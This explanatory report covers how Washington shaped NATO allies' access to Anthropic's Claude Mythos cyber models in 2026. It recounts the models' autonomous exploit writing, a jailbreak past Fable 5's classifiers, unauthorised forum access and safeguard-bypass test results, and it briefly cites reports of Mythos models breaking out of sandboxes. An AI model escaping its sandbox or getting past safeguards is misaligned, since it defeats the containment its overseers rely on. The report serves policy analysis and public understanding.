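# US control of NATO allies' access to Claude Mythos before the July 2026 Ankara summit

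## What was reported before the Ankara summit, and the background to it

Claude Mythos is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic. The models are better than all but the most skilled human specialists at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, so Anthropic offers the models only to users it has vetted. In 2026 the US government became increasingly involved in deciding who those users could be. Those who asked for Mythos and had to wait included European governments allied with the United States in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO).

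On 5 July 2026, two days before NATO's leaders met in Ankara, the technology news site The Next Web published *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. The site mainly argued that President Donald Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the United States decides which allies get the world's most advanced AI. It also predicted that the summit would hardly discuss the matter.

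The article also reported that US agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. At first, only a few other countries, including the United Kingdom, had been able to evaluate it. In June the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models and then relented. The White House had also limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of approved American firms. Europeans were frustrated and were pursuing their own projects as a hedge, such as the defence AI alliance between Germany's Helsing and France's Mistral.

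Much of this is second-hand, as The Next Web attributes the claim about leverage and most of its quotations to Politico. Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic e l'AI al centro del vertice NATO* (2026), an Italian trade-press account of the same Politico article, matches The Next Web's account on nearly every point, so the outline of what Politico reported is fairly certain.

The Next Web cites four people by name. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faces and that the alliance had to adapt. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, expected talks on the sidelines of the summit. Laura Galante of the Center for European Policy Analysis spoke about Ukraine. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she was going partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI models. An unnamed official predicted that the closing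 statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly, and an unnamed State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted" AI. Cybersecurity Italia also cites an unnamed White House official, who said the administration was still working with allies on their collective security. The Next Web gives no source for its claim that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test.

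Nobody in these accounts, named or unnamed, says that Washington was using access as a bargaining chip. Shaheen comes closest by mentioning reassurance, which allies would not need if they felt secure about access. The journalists inferred the leverage from what the administration did in June. Their inference may still be a good one, and Anthropic's own documents confirm the main event behind it.

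### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the first of the models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The company's earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, but poor at developing exploits, which are the code or procedures that use those flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account by Anthropic's own staff, compares the new model with the previous one, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more cases.

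In another test, they ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five, where five means the attacker fully controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten programs that had the latest fixes installed.

The model needed little human help. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial findings. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that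 a remote attacker could use to crash the machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

These are Anthropic's figures for its own model, and outsiders could check few of them in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and the company was withholding the details. Professional reviewers under contract to Anthropic read 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

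Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company would give Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than sell it generally. The aim was for them to find and fix their own flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners were large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Glasswing began as a programme for companies and software maintainers, not for sharing technology among allied governments.

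Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also announced that about 150 more organisations were joining, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and that each had to meet security requirements before starting. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

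On 9 June Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explained at the launch that the system passes Fable users' risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

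The screening depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well. As a result, a user who found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, would probably still not reach anything harmful. The issue behind the export order of 12 June, which covered both the public model and the restricted one, was whether one particular jailbreak had done so.

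### NATO and the American agencies

NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries, including the United States and Canada, and most of its members are European. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The members' leaders meet at summits and act by agreement. In remarks on the 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO (2025) explained that "we agreed" meant that 32 leaders had said yes. Because the United States is one of the 32, a subject on which it and its allies disagree is awkward to address in a joint text.

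NATO also has its own staff and computer networks, and the NATO Communications and Information Agency runs and defends those networks. Member governments run separate networks, and companies in member countries, such as banks and power companies, have their own systems. "NATO allies' access" can refer to any of these, and access differed among them.

Ankara's agenda had a place for AI. The Next Web mentions a track on "emerging and disruptive technologies", NATO's usual phrase for such innovations. NATO's *Emerging and disruptive technologies* says they offer its militaries new opportunities and also create new threats. But leaders had little time. PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey* expected a working session of about three hours, with most of the debate on how many troops the United States would keep in Europe and on the fallout from the US-Israeli war on Iran.

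On the American side, several bodies had a hand in the story:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, the legal rules under which an item may not go to certain countries or people without a government licence.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. Its researchers examined Fable's safeguards both before and after Anthropic strengthened them in June.
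- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cyber policy. Anthropic lists it first among the offices it worked with while the government was preparing an executive order on advanced AI, dated 2 June.
- The National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, were users: both tested Mythos.

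Managing relations with allies is the State Department's job, not that of any of these bodies. According to The Next Web, the department's cyber bureau was being reorganised and sent nobody to Ankara.

### Chronology

These governments were also dealing with the most capable AI models outside NATO. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Union and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to the models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a lunch at the G7 summit in France, at about the time of the export order, where leaders met the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also describes a European Commission plan, published in July, to find structured ways for Europeans to get secure access to advanced AI.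 The table draws on the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* for the Ankara declaration, and on The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) for the autumn conference in its last rows.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
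| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing's first 50 or so | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Date of the US executive order on advanced AI innovation and security | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic switches them off for everyone | Anthropic |
| Mid-June | G7 leaders meet the heads of three AI companies in France | German Marshall Fund |
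| Late June | The EU and several European governments join Pax Silica | Axios |
| 26 June | The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide | Anthropic |
| 5 July | The Next Web publishes its report on Ankara | The Next Web |
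| 7–8 July | NATO leaders meet in Ankara and reaffirm Article 5 | Atlantic Council |
| July | The European Commission issues its action plan on cybersecurity and AI | German Marshall Fund |
| September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a three-tier access programme and moves Glasswing members into it | Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
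| November | NATO members and Ukraine discuss military AI at the NATO Edge conference in Izmir | The News International |

### Where the report and the documents differ

The dates matter because The Next Web's article blurs some of them, and the blurring makes Washington's conduct look different from what it was.

Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had expanded it "to around 150 organisations". This small mistake probably arose in the retelling, since Cybersecurity Italia worked from the same Politico article and reported 150 *new* organisations. The Next Web and Cybersecurity Italia also both count the EU among the beneficiaries, which Anthropic's announcement does not confirm. The company gave the number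 of countries but declined to name the participants.

Anthropic announced the expansion on 2 June, after what it called close collaboration with its partners, the US government and others. The administration closed access with the export order ten days later, then reopened it in stages that month, starting with Americans. The Next Web describes the expansion first, says that it came after "weeks of whiplash from Washington", and only then turns to the export controls. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the administration shut allies out and afterwards let more of them in.

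The controls had been lifted five days before The Next Web's article appeared, as the article itself reports. It gives the length of the "blackout" as 18 days, which is correct for the order but less accurate for users. Some American organisations could use Mythos 5 again after the government's approval of 26 June, while Fable's customers waited until 1 July. The end of the order did not necessarily restore access for Glasswing's foreign members. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on widening access to Mythos 5, and its one-line update the next day announced that both models were back without saying whether that included partners abroad.

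According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. That is narrower than "forcing a worldwide shutdown" suggests. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It left its other models running.

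Errors of this kind grow as a story is retold. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* tells much the same story without mentioning Politico, but it repeats the figure of 150 as if it were the total and moves the expansion to July, after the export controls. It does not mention that the government had lifted those controls. Someone who had read only this article would have thought on the eve of the summit that they were still in force.

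Much of the claim survives once the dates are corrected, but it combines several separate claims. The first is about what allies wanted. A place in Glasswing, early access to a model for a government tester and a subscription to Fable are different kinds of access, and a country could have one without the others. The second is about how Washington exercised control, given that a formal order existed for only 18 days and allies were waiting for Mythos both before and after it. The third is about why Washington refused. An official might refuse because they think a model is too dangerous to share or because they want something in return, and the refusal would look the same to allies. Whether the refusals gave Trump any leverage depends on how allies responded, particularly whether any of them gave something up to get access. And if access mattered as much to the allies as The Next Web reported,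 it is odd that two days before the summit the 32 governments had left it off the main agenda.

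## What access to Mythos meant, and which allies had it

Europeans asked for different kinds of access to Mythos in the spring of 2026. Central bankers wanted banks to be able to use it to check their own software, national cyber agencies wanted to test the model themselves, and the European Commission wanted an EU agency to join Project Glasswing. The kind of access an organization got determined what it could do with the model and whose permission it needed.

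### The kinds of access

The United Kingdom had pre-release access through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested Mythos Preview before the launch. The institute examines the most capable models by voluntary agreement with their makers, so formally only the institute and the company have to agree. It published its assessment the week after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The institute judged Preview a significant leap over earlier models, but could not say with certainty whether it could break into well-defended systems. Such results help a government decide how worried to be, but they do not fix anything, because the institute tests the model rather than using it to find flaws in the systems of the country's hospitals and ministries.

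A company in Glasswing could use Mythos to fix flaws, but only in its own systems. Anthropic expected partners to search their code for flaws, probe finished programs without looking at the source code, and stage attacks on their own networks. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic chose the partners, and the published terms encourage them to share what they learn with one another but do not require them to pass findings to a government.

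A government's cyber agency would want the model to defend official networks, and an intelligence agency might want it for more than defence, as the American tests for digital espionage showed. Supplying a government is therefore more sensitive than supplying a bank. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company was interested in offering Mythos to governments allied with the United States, but had warned against using it for undemocratic purposes or against a country's own citizens. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian article based largely on the Financial Times, reports both remarks.

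An international body has to satisfy its own institution's rules as well as the supplier's. The best-documented case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Access to Offensive AI Model*, a trade-press report, explains that the EU first had to set up internal procedures and security safeguards. According to Mediafax, the negotiators also discussed how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA was using the model. The Commission could not insist on access because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* pointed out, the EU's AI Act has no mechanism to make an American company share its strongest model with European regulators.

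An allied ministry could subscribe to Fable without any of this, as long as the US government allowed Fable to be sold. But Fable's classifiers blocked nearly all of the work a cyber agency would want Mythos for.

### The expansion of 2 June

Glasswing's first 50 or so members were mostly American. The 150 or so that Anthropic invited on 2 June were based in more than 15 countries, and the company said it wanted to reach many more countries later. It chose organisations based on how much damage a successful attack on their code could do. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose software other organisations, including governments, rely on. The invited organisations had to meet security requirements before getting access, so some may have started using Mythos much later.

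The Financial Times named the countries, though Anthropic did not. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* reproduces the list of 14 countries, eight of which are NATO members.

| Group | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| On the June list and in NATO | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 8 |
| On the June list, outside NATO | Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland | 6 |
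| In NATO, not on the list, but with known holders | United Kingdom, United States | 2 |
| In NATO, with no holder on the list | Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Turkey | 22 |

The June list covers eight of NATO's 32 members, and adding the United States and the United Kingdom brings the total to ten. By contrast, all five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had at least one holder. The list includes neither Turkey, the summit's host, nor any of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia. Anthropic's stated criterion was the reach of the code, so this pattern probably reflects where the makers of widely used software have their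 headquarters more than anyone's view of which allies deserved help.

The list may also be incomplete. TechCrunch, which had asked Anthropic to confirm the details, attributed it to a single unnamed person in *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*. It has only 14 names, too few for "more than 15 countries". Adding the United States and the United Kingdom would bring the total to 16, and the June group did include American companies such as the identity-management firm Okta, but that is only a guess at how Anthropic counted. Greece is also missing from the list, although the Financial Times named ENISA, which has its seat in Athens, as a participant.

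A country's presence on the list is also weak evidence that its government used the model. The reported participants include Euroclear, which settles securities trades, and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. Both have their headquarters in Belgium, as does NATO. Those three would be enough to put Belgium on the list even if no Belgian official had used the model. The press named no organisation for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain or Sweden.

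When a vendor fixes a flaw that Mythos found, every customer who installs the update is safer, including those in the 22 countries where no one was reported to have access. The governments of those countries got some of the protection, but they could not choose what the model examined or see what it found before the vendor released a fix.

### Whether foreign partners kept the older model

The export order of 12 June did not name Mythos Preview, the version Glasswing had used since April, so a foreign partner could in principle have kept using Preview while the newer models were unavailable.

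*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some early testers still had Preview a week after the order. Two American companies confirmed that they did: Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, which draws on the same report, adds that other participants lost access after the order, including ENISA. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg.

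It is unclear what ENISA lost. Its spokesperson said on 1 June that access had "been offered but the conditions are still being agreed", and ENISA started testing only around September. The order probably interrupted the offer before ENISA had a working account. The public record also does not establish whether all the other foreign partners lost Preview, since neither article shows that they did or names one that kept it.

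Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions were regaining access to Mythos 5 after the government's decision of 26 June. The permission covered their employees who were not US citizens, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model, but a French company still needed a licence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations even after the government lifted the order on 30 June.

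### What the allies had when the summit opened

According to Mediafax, the British government was the only body outside the United States known to have access to Mythos at the start of June, but The Next Web reported that some British financial institutions had recently got access too.

Germany asked for access repeatedly and got little. Of the eight European national cyber agencies that Politico spoke to in April, only Germany's, the BSI, said it was in talks with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that these talks had given the BSI some understanding of how the model worked but no chance to test it. Reuters' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 21 April Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have Mythos, both to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. Theurer, a banking supervisor at the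 same central bank, wanted the Commission and European governments to make a formal request. *Banks worried* quotes him as saying they should approach the company, "or rather the United States". At least one senior German official thus believed in April, well before any export order, that the decision lay with Washington. The June list suggests that some German organisations later joined Glasswing, but the BSI is not among the reported participants.

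The Commission came closer to getting access. It held four or five meetings with Anthropic, and its officials flew to San Francisco in late May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) then reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. But on 1 July, after the export controls had ended, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about getting Mythos. Axios reported that in the meantime the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a rival cybersecurity model from OpenAI. On 5 July, The Next Web included the EU in the June expansion, but the EU had not yet been able to use the access it was offered.

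Whether NATO itself had access is harder to establish. The Financial Times named the alliance as a participant in the June group, and TechCrunch and Techzine repeated this, but neither quotes NATO or Anthropic confirming it. The reports do not specify which part of NATO would use the model or whether anyone there had started. If the NATO Communications and Information Agency had Mythos, it could have checked the alliance's own networks, but that would not have given any of the 32 defence ministries access to the model.

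| Holder | Position on 7 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| US agencies and companies | Agencies were testing Mythos; more than 100 organisations had permission to use Mythos 5 |
| UK government | UK AISI had tested Preview before its launch |
| UK companies | Some financial institutions had reported access |
| German government | The BSI had held talks; no reported use |
| Organisations in the eight NATO countries on the June list | Reported places in Glasswing; no Mythos 5; use of Preview unclear |
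| ENISA | An offer, with negotiations continuing |
| NATO as an organisation | A reported place in Glasswing; no confirmed use |
| The other 22 members | No reported holder of Mythos |

Fable was on sale again in all of these countries.

### From August to December

In August, Anthropic began giving customers Mythos's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code the customer owns. The tool returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers cannot give the model other instructions, such as asking it for an exploit, so Anthropic considered the risk much lower. The announcement sets no limit by country. An allied company that only wanted its code checked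 could therefore meet much of that need without joining Glasswing.

Direct use opened up more slowly. Techzine reported in September that ENISA was at last testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. According to an unnamed insider, UK AISI did not get it either, so even the best-placed ally was behind for a time. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), states that only certain verified American organisations could use 5.1 before October. The post is a weak source, but it fits what happened to ENISA and UK AISI.

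On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less restricted models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models:

- **Defense Access** is for investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming that suspected flaws are real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
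- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks and is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. The limit is 25 users.

The tiers differ greatly in practice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5, a publicly sold Anthropic model, had to plan and carry out cyber operations in several stages. Anthropic ran the model five times on each of ten challenges. Without membership of the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the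 50. An agency with Mythos in the lowest tier would probably meet many of the same blocks if it tried to simulate a full attack.

The important change for allied governments is who decides on access. In its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic promises a decision on Defense Access within about two days and mentions the US government only for the top tier, where US officials help review every application. Government teams may apply, and the rules contain no list of eligible countries. On paper, the BSI could apply for Mythos on much the same terms as an American bank. But Anthropic has not published a membership list, and the rules don't show whether any allied government has joined.

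Some of the conditions may still put governments off. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, which raises a concern that also came up in the ENISA talks, that a foreign company could see into official systems. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems, so a national cyber agency that wanted to examine hospitals or power companies would probably need separate approval. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security. It is unclear from this whether a member such as ENISA, which had Mythos 5, needed fresh approval for newer models.

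Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that UK AISI tested the underlying model before its release, so the British had regained the early access they had apparently lost with 5.1. Anthropic also offered the new version through Claude Security to Enterprise customers who had not gone through verification. By then the restricted model's lead over Opus 5.5 in finding flaws was fairly modest on at least one test. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%.

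The most recent step, announced on 30 November in Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), offered Mythos 5.2 only to verified US public bodies, through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud service built for US government work and run by US citizens. GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on material covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. This implies that an allied defence ministry holding such material cannot yet run Mythos on it in any other cloud region, even if Anthropic has approved the ministry for everything else.

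## How Washington controlled access without a legal order

The export order of 12 June 2026 was in force for only 18 days. For the rest of the year, no published US rule stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to an allied government. Allies still waited for access, and Anthropic continued to consult the White House before granting it.

Informal control means that a company withholds a model because the government has asked it to, or because it expects the government to object, although no rule forbids the release. A licence requirement would make it illegal to release the model without permission. A company may also withhold a model out of its own caution, in which case it would do so even if no official objected. An ally waiting for access can't easily tell which of the three applies, but each should leave different evidence.

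| Evidence | Licence requirement | Informal control | The company's own caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A rule or official letter citing a legal power | A request, usually private, or an expected objection | The company's own assessment of the risk |
| The company's wishes | Make no difference | The company wanted a wider release | The company wanted a narrow release |
| Cost of going ahead | Legal penalties | Official displeasure, and perhaps a formal order later | None from the government |
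| What ends the restriction | A licence, or repeal of the rule | Officials drop their objection | Better safeguards, or a lower estimate of the risk |

A company worried about misuse would judge applicants by how well they can protect the model, so a careful German bank should do as well as a careful American one. If only foreign applicants have to wait, the government is more likely than the company to be the cause.

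### The White House's objections in spring

Anthropic itself chose who got access at the April launch, when all 12 of its closest partners were based in the United States. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, a Romanian article relaying Politico, says Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials but reports no objection from them. UK AISI had already tested the model by then, so foreign governments were not entirely shut out.

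The Wall Street Journal first reported an objection at the end of the month, and an administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that officials had told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 companies and organisations. The Journal's unnamed sources said officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use. Security was also a concern. A small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

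Neither worry was specific to allies. The reports don't include the nationalities of the 70, and a shortage of computing power would be as good a reason to refuse an American hospital as a French one.

Anthropic disputed the officials' reason for objecting. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties. So Anthropic planned to expand access, and when officials objected, it negotiated with them although no known rule required it to, which fits informal control much better than caution.

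Anthropic also had a reason not to provoke the White House. Earlier in the year, its talks with the Pentagon had broken down over how the military could use its AI in classified settings. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court. Axios reported that by the time of the objection, the White House had begun to improve relations with Anthropic because agencies wanted Mythos.

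The evidence about foreign governments is thinner and comes mainly from CNBC. A repost of its report on the site MEXC cites a person familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic had told EU officials to seek US permission and that the White House was concerned about sharing Mythos with non-US governments in general, not just the EU. Quartz (2026), also drawing on CNBC, reported that Anthropic would not give any foreign government access without Washington's clearance. In late May, one of Bloomberg's sources also expected the EU to need US approval, according to Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

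Schaefer (2026) offered a rival explanation on 12 May in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. He attributed the decision to Anthropic, while noting the White House's concerns. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to him that the company might simply want the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. Law said that UK AISI had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

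OpenAI's conduct gives this some support. Days earlier, it had begun sharing its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with EU authorities, and no one reported that the White House tried to stop it. Either officials thought Mythos was more dangerous, or Anthropic's reluctance caused part of the delay. If Anthropic was reluctant to give European regulators its model, it might have found it convenient to send them to Washington first. But another of Bloomberg's sources said in late May that Anthropic was urgently trying to expand access in Europe, which makes such reluctance less likely.

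The objection did not last. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic told the European Commission over the weekend of 30 and 31 May that ENISA could join Glasswing. The expansion of 2 June was roughly twice the size of the one the White House had opposed about five weeks earlier. The reason officials changed their minds is not publicly known.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the same day. He had earlier delayed it, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

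The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
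3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early.

All of this is voluntary for the company. The order does not define "trusted partner" or mention allies or foreign governments. Its examples of who should get help with cybersecurity tools are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all of which are domestic. A foreign government could perhaps qualify as a trusted partner, but the order gives it no basis for insisting on that status.

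The order also contains a licensing clause, which officials later cited as proof that companies need no permission. Under that clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. But the clause doesn't affect powers under other laws, which a later section of the order expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later, when it imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

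### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through something similar later in June, without a legal order. Two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first request of its kind before a launch. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the release with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

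Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), however, OpenAI said it had started with a limited preview "at their request", with partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". Sharing a list of names is not the same as submitting it for approval, so OpenAI may have had more say over the list than Axios' account implies.

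Caution on OpenAI's part can't explain the restriction. OpenAI judged that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell below the "critical" level in its safety framework. The company complied anyway, calling compliance the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. It also said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because the process kept good tools from "global partners who need them".

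CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, the first day of the Ankara summit, a source told Axios that OpenAI had permission to release the model, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

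Both accounts can be accurate. The law did not require OpenAI to get permission, but OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. The delay to GPT-5.6 affected OpenAI and most of its American customers, so Washington's actions were not only a quarrel with Anthropic or a policy aimed only at foreigners.

### Foreign access after the export order

By the eve of the Ankara summit, Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either of its newest models. But only some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was continuing "to coordinate with the government" on access for Glasswing's other "domestic and international partners".

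"Coordinate" could mean anything from keeping officials informed to asking for their consent. Since the phrase also covers domestic partners, some American members must also have been waiting, so nationality was not the only test. Anthropic's own caution explains part of the restriction. In the same announcement, it called Mythos 5 "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". That is a good reason to vet users, but a weaker one for keeping the model from an organisation that Anthropic had already admitted to Glasswing. The most likely explanation for that further wait is that the government had not yet agreed.

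Axios reported on 2 July that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access whenever it saw fit. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with those testers, and supply computing power for government research. It described much of this as building on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The arrangement gives officials a regular chance to raise concerns before a release, whether or not any rule lets them block it.

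Anthropic asked for a firmer arrangement, a "durable, transparent process" with rules set in regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. In early July there seemed to be some prospect of this. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that voluntary standards under negotiation would clarify who could get new models in the United States and abroad.

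### The framework nobody outside could read

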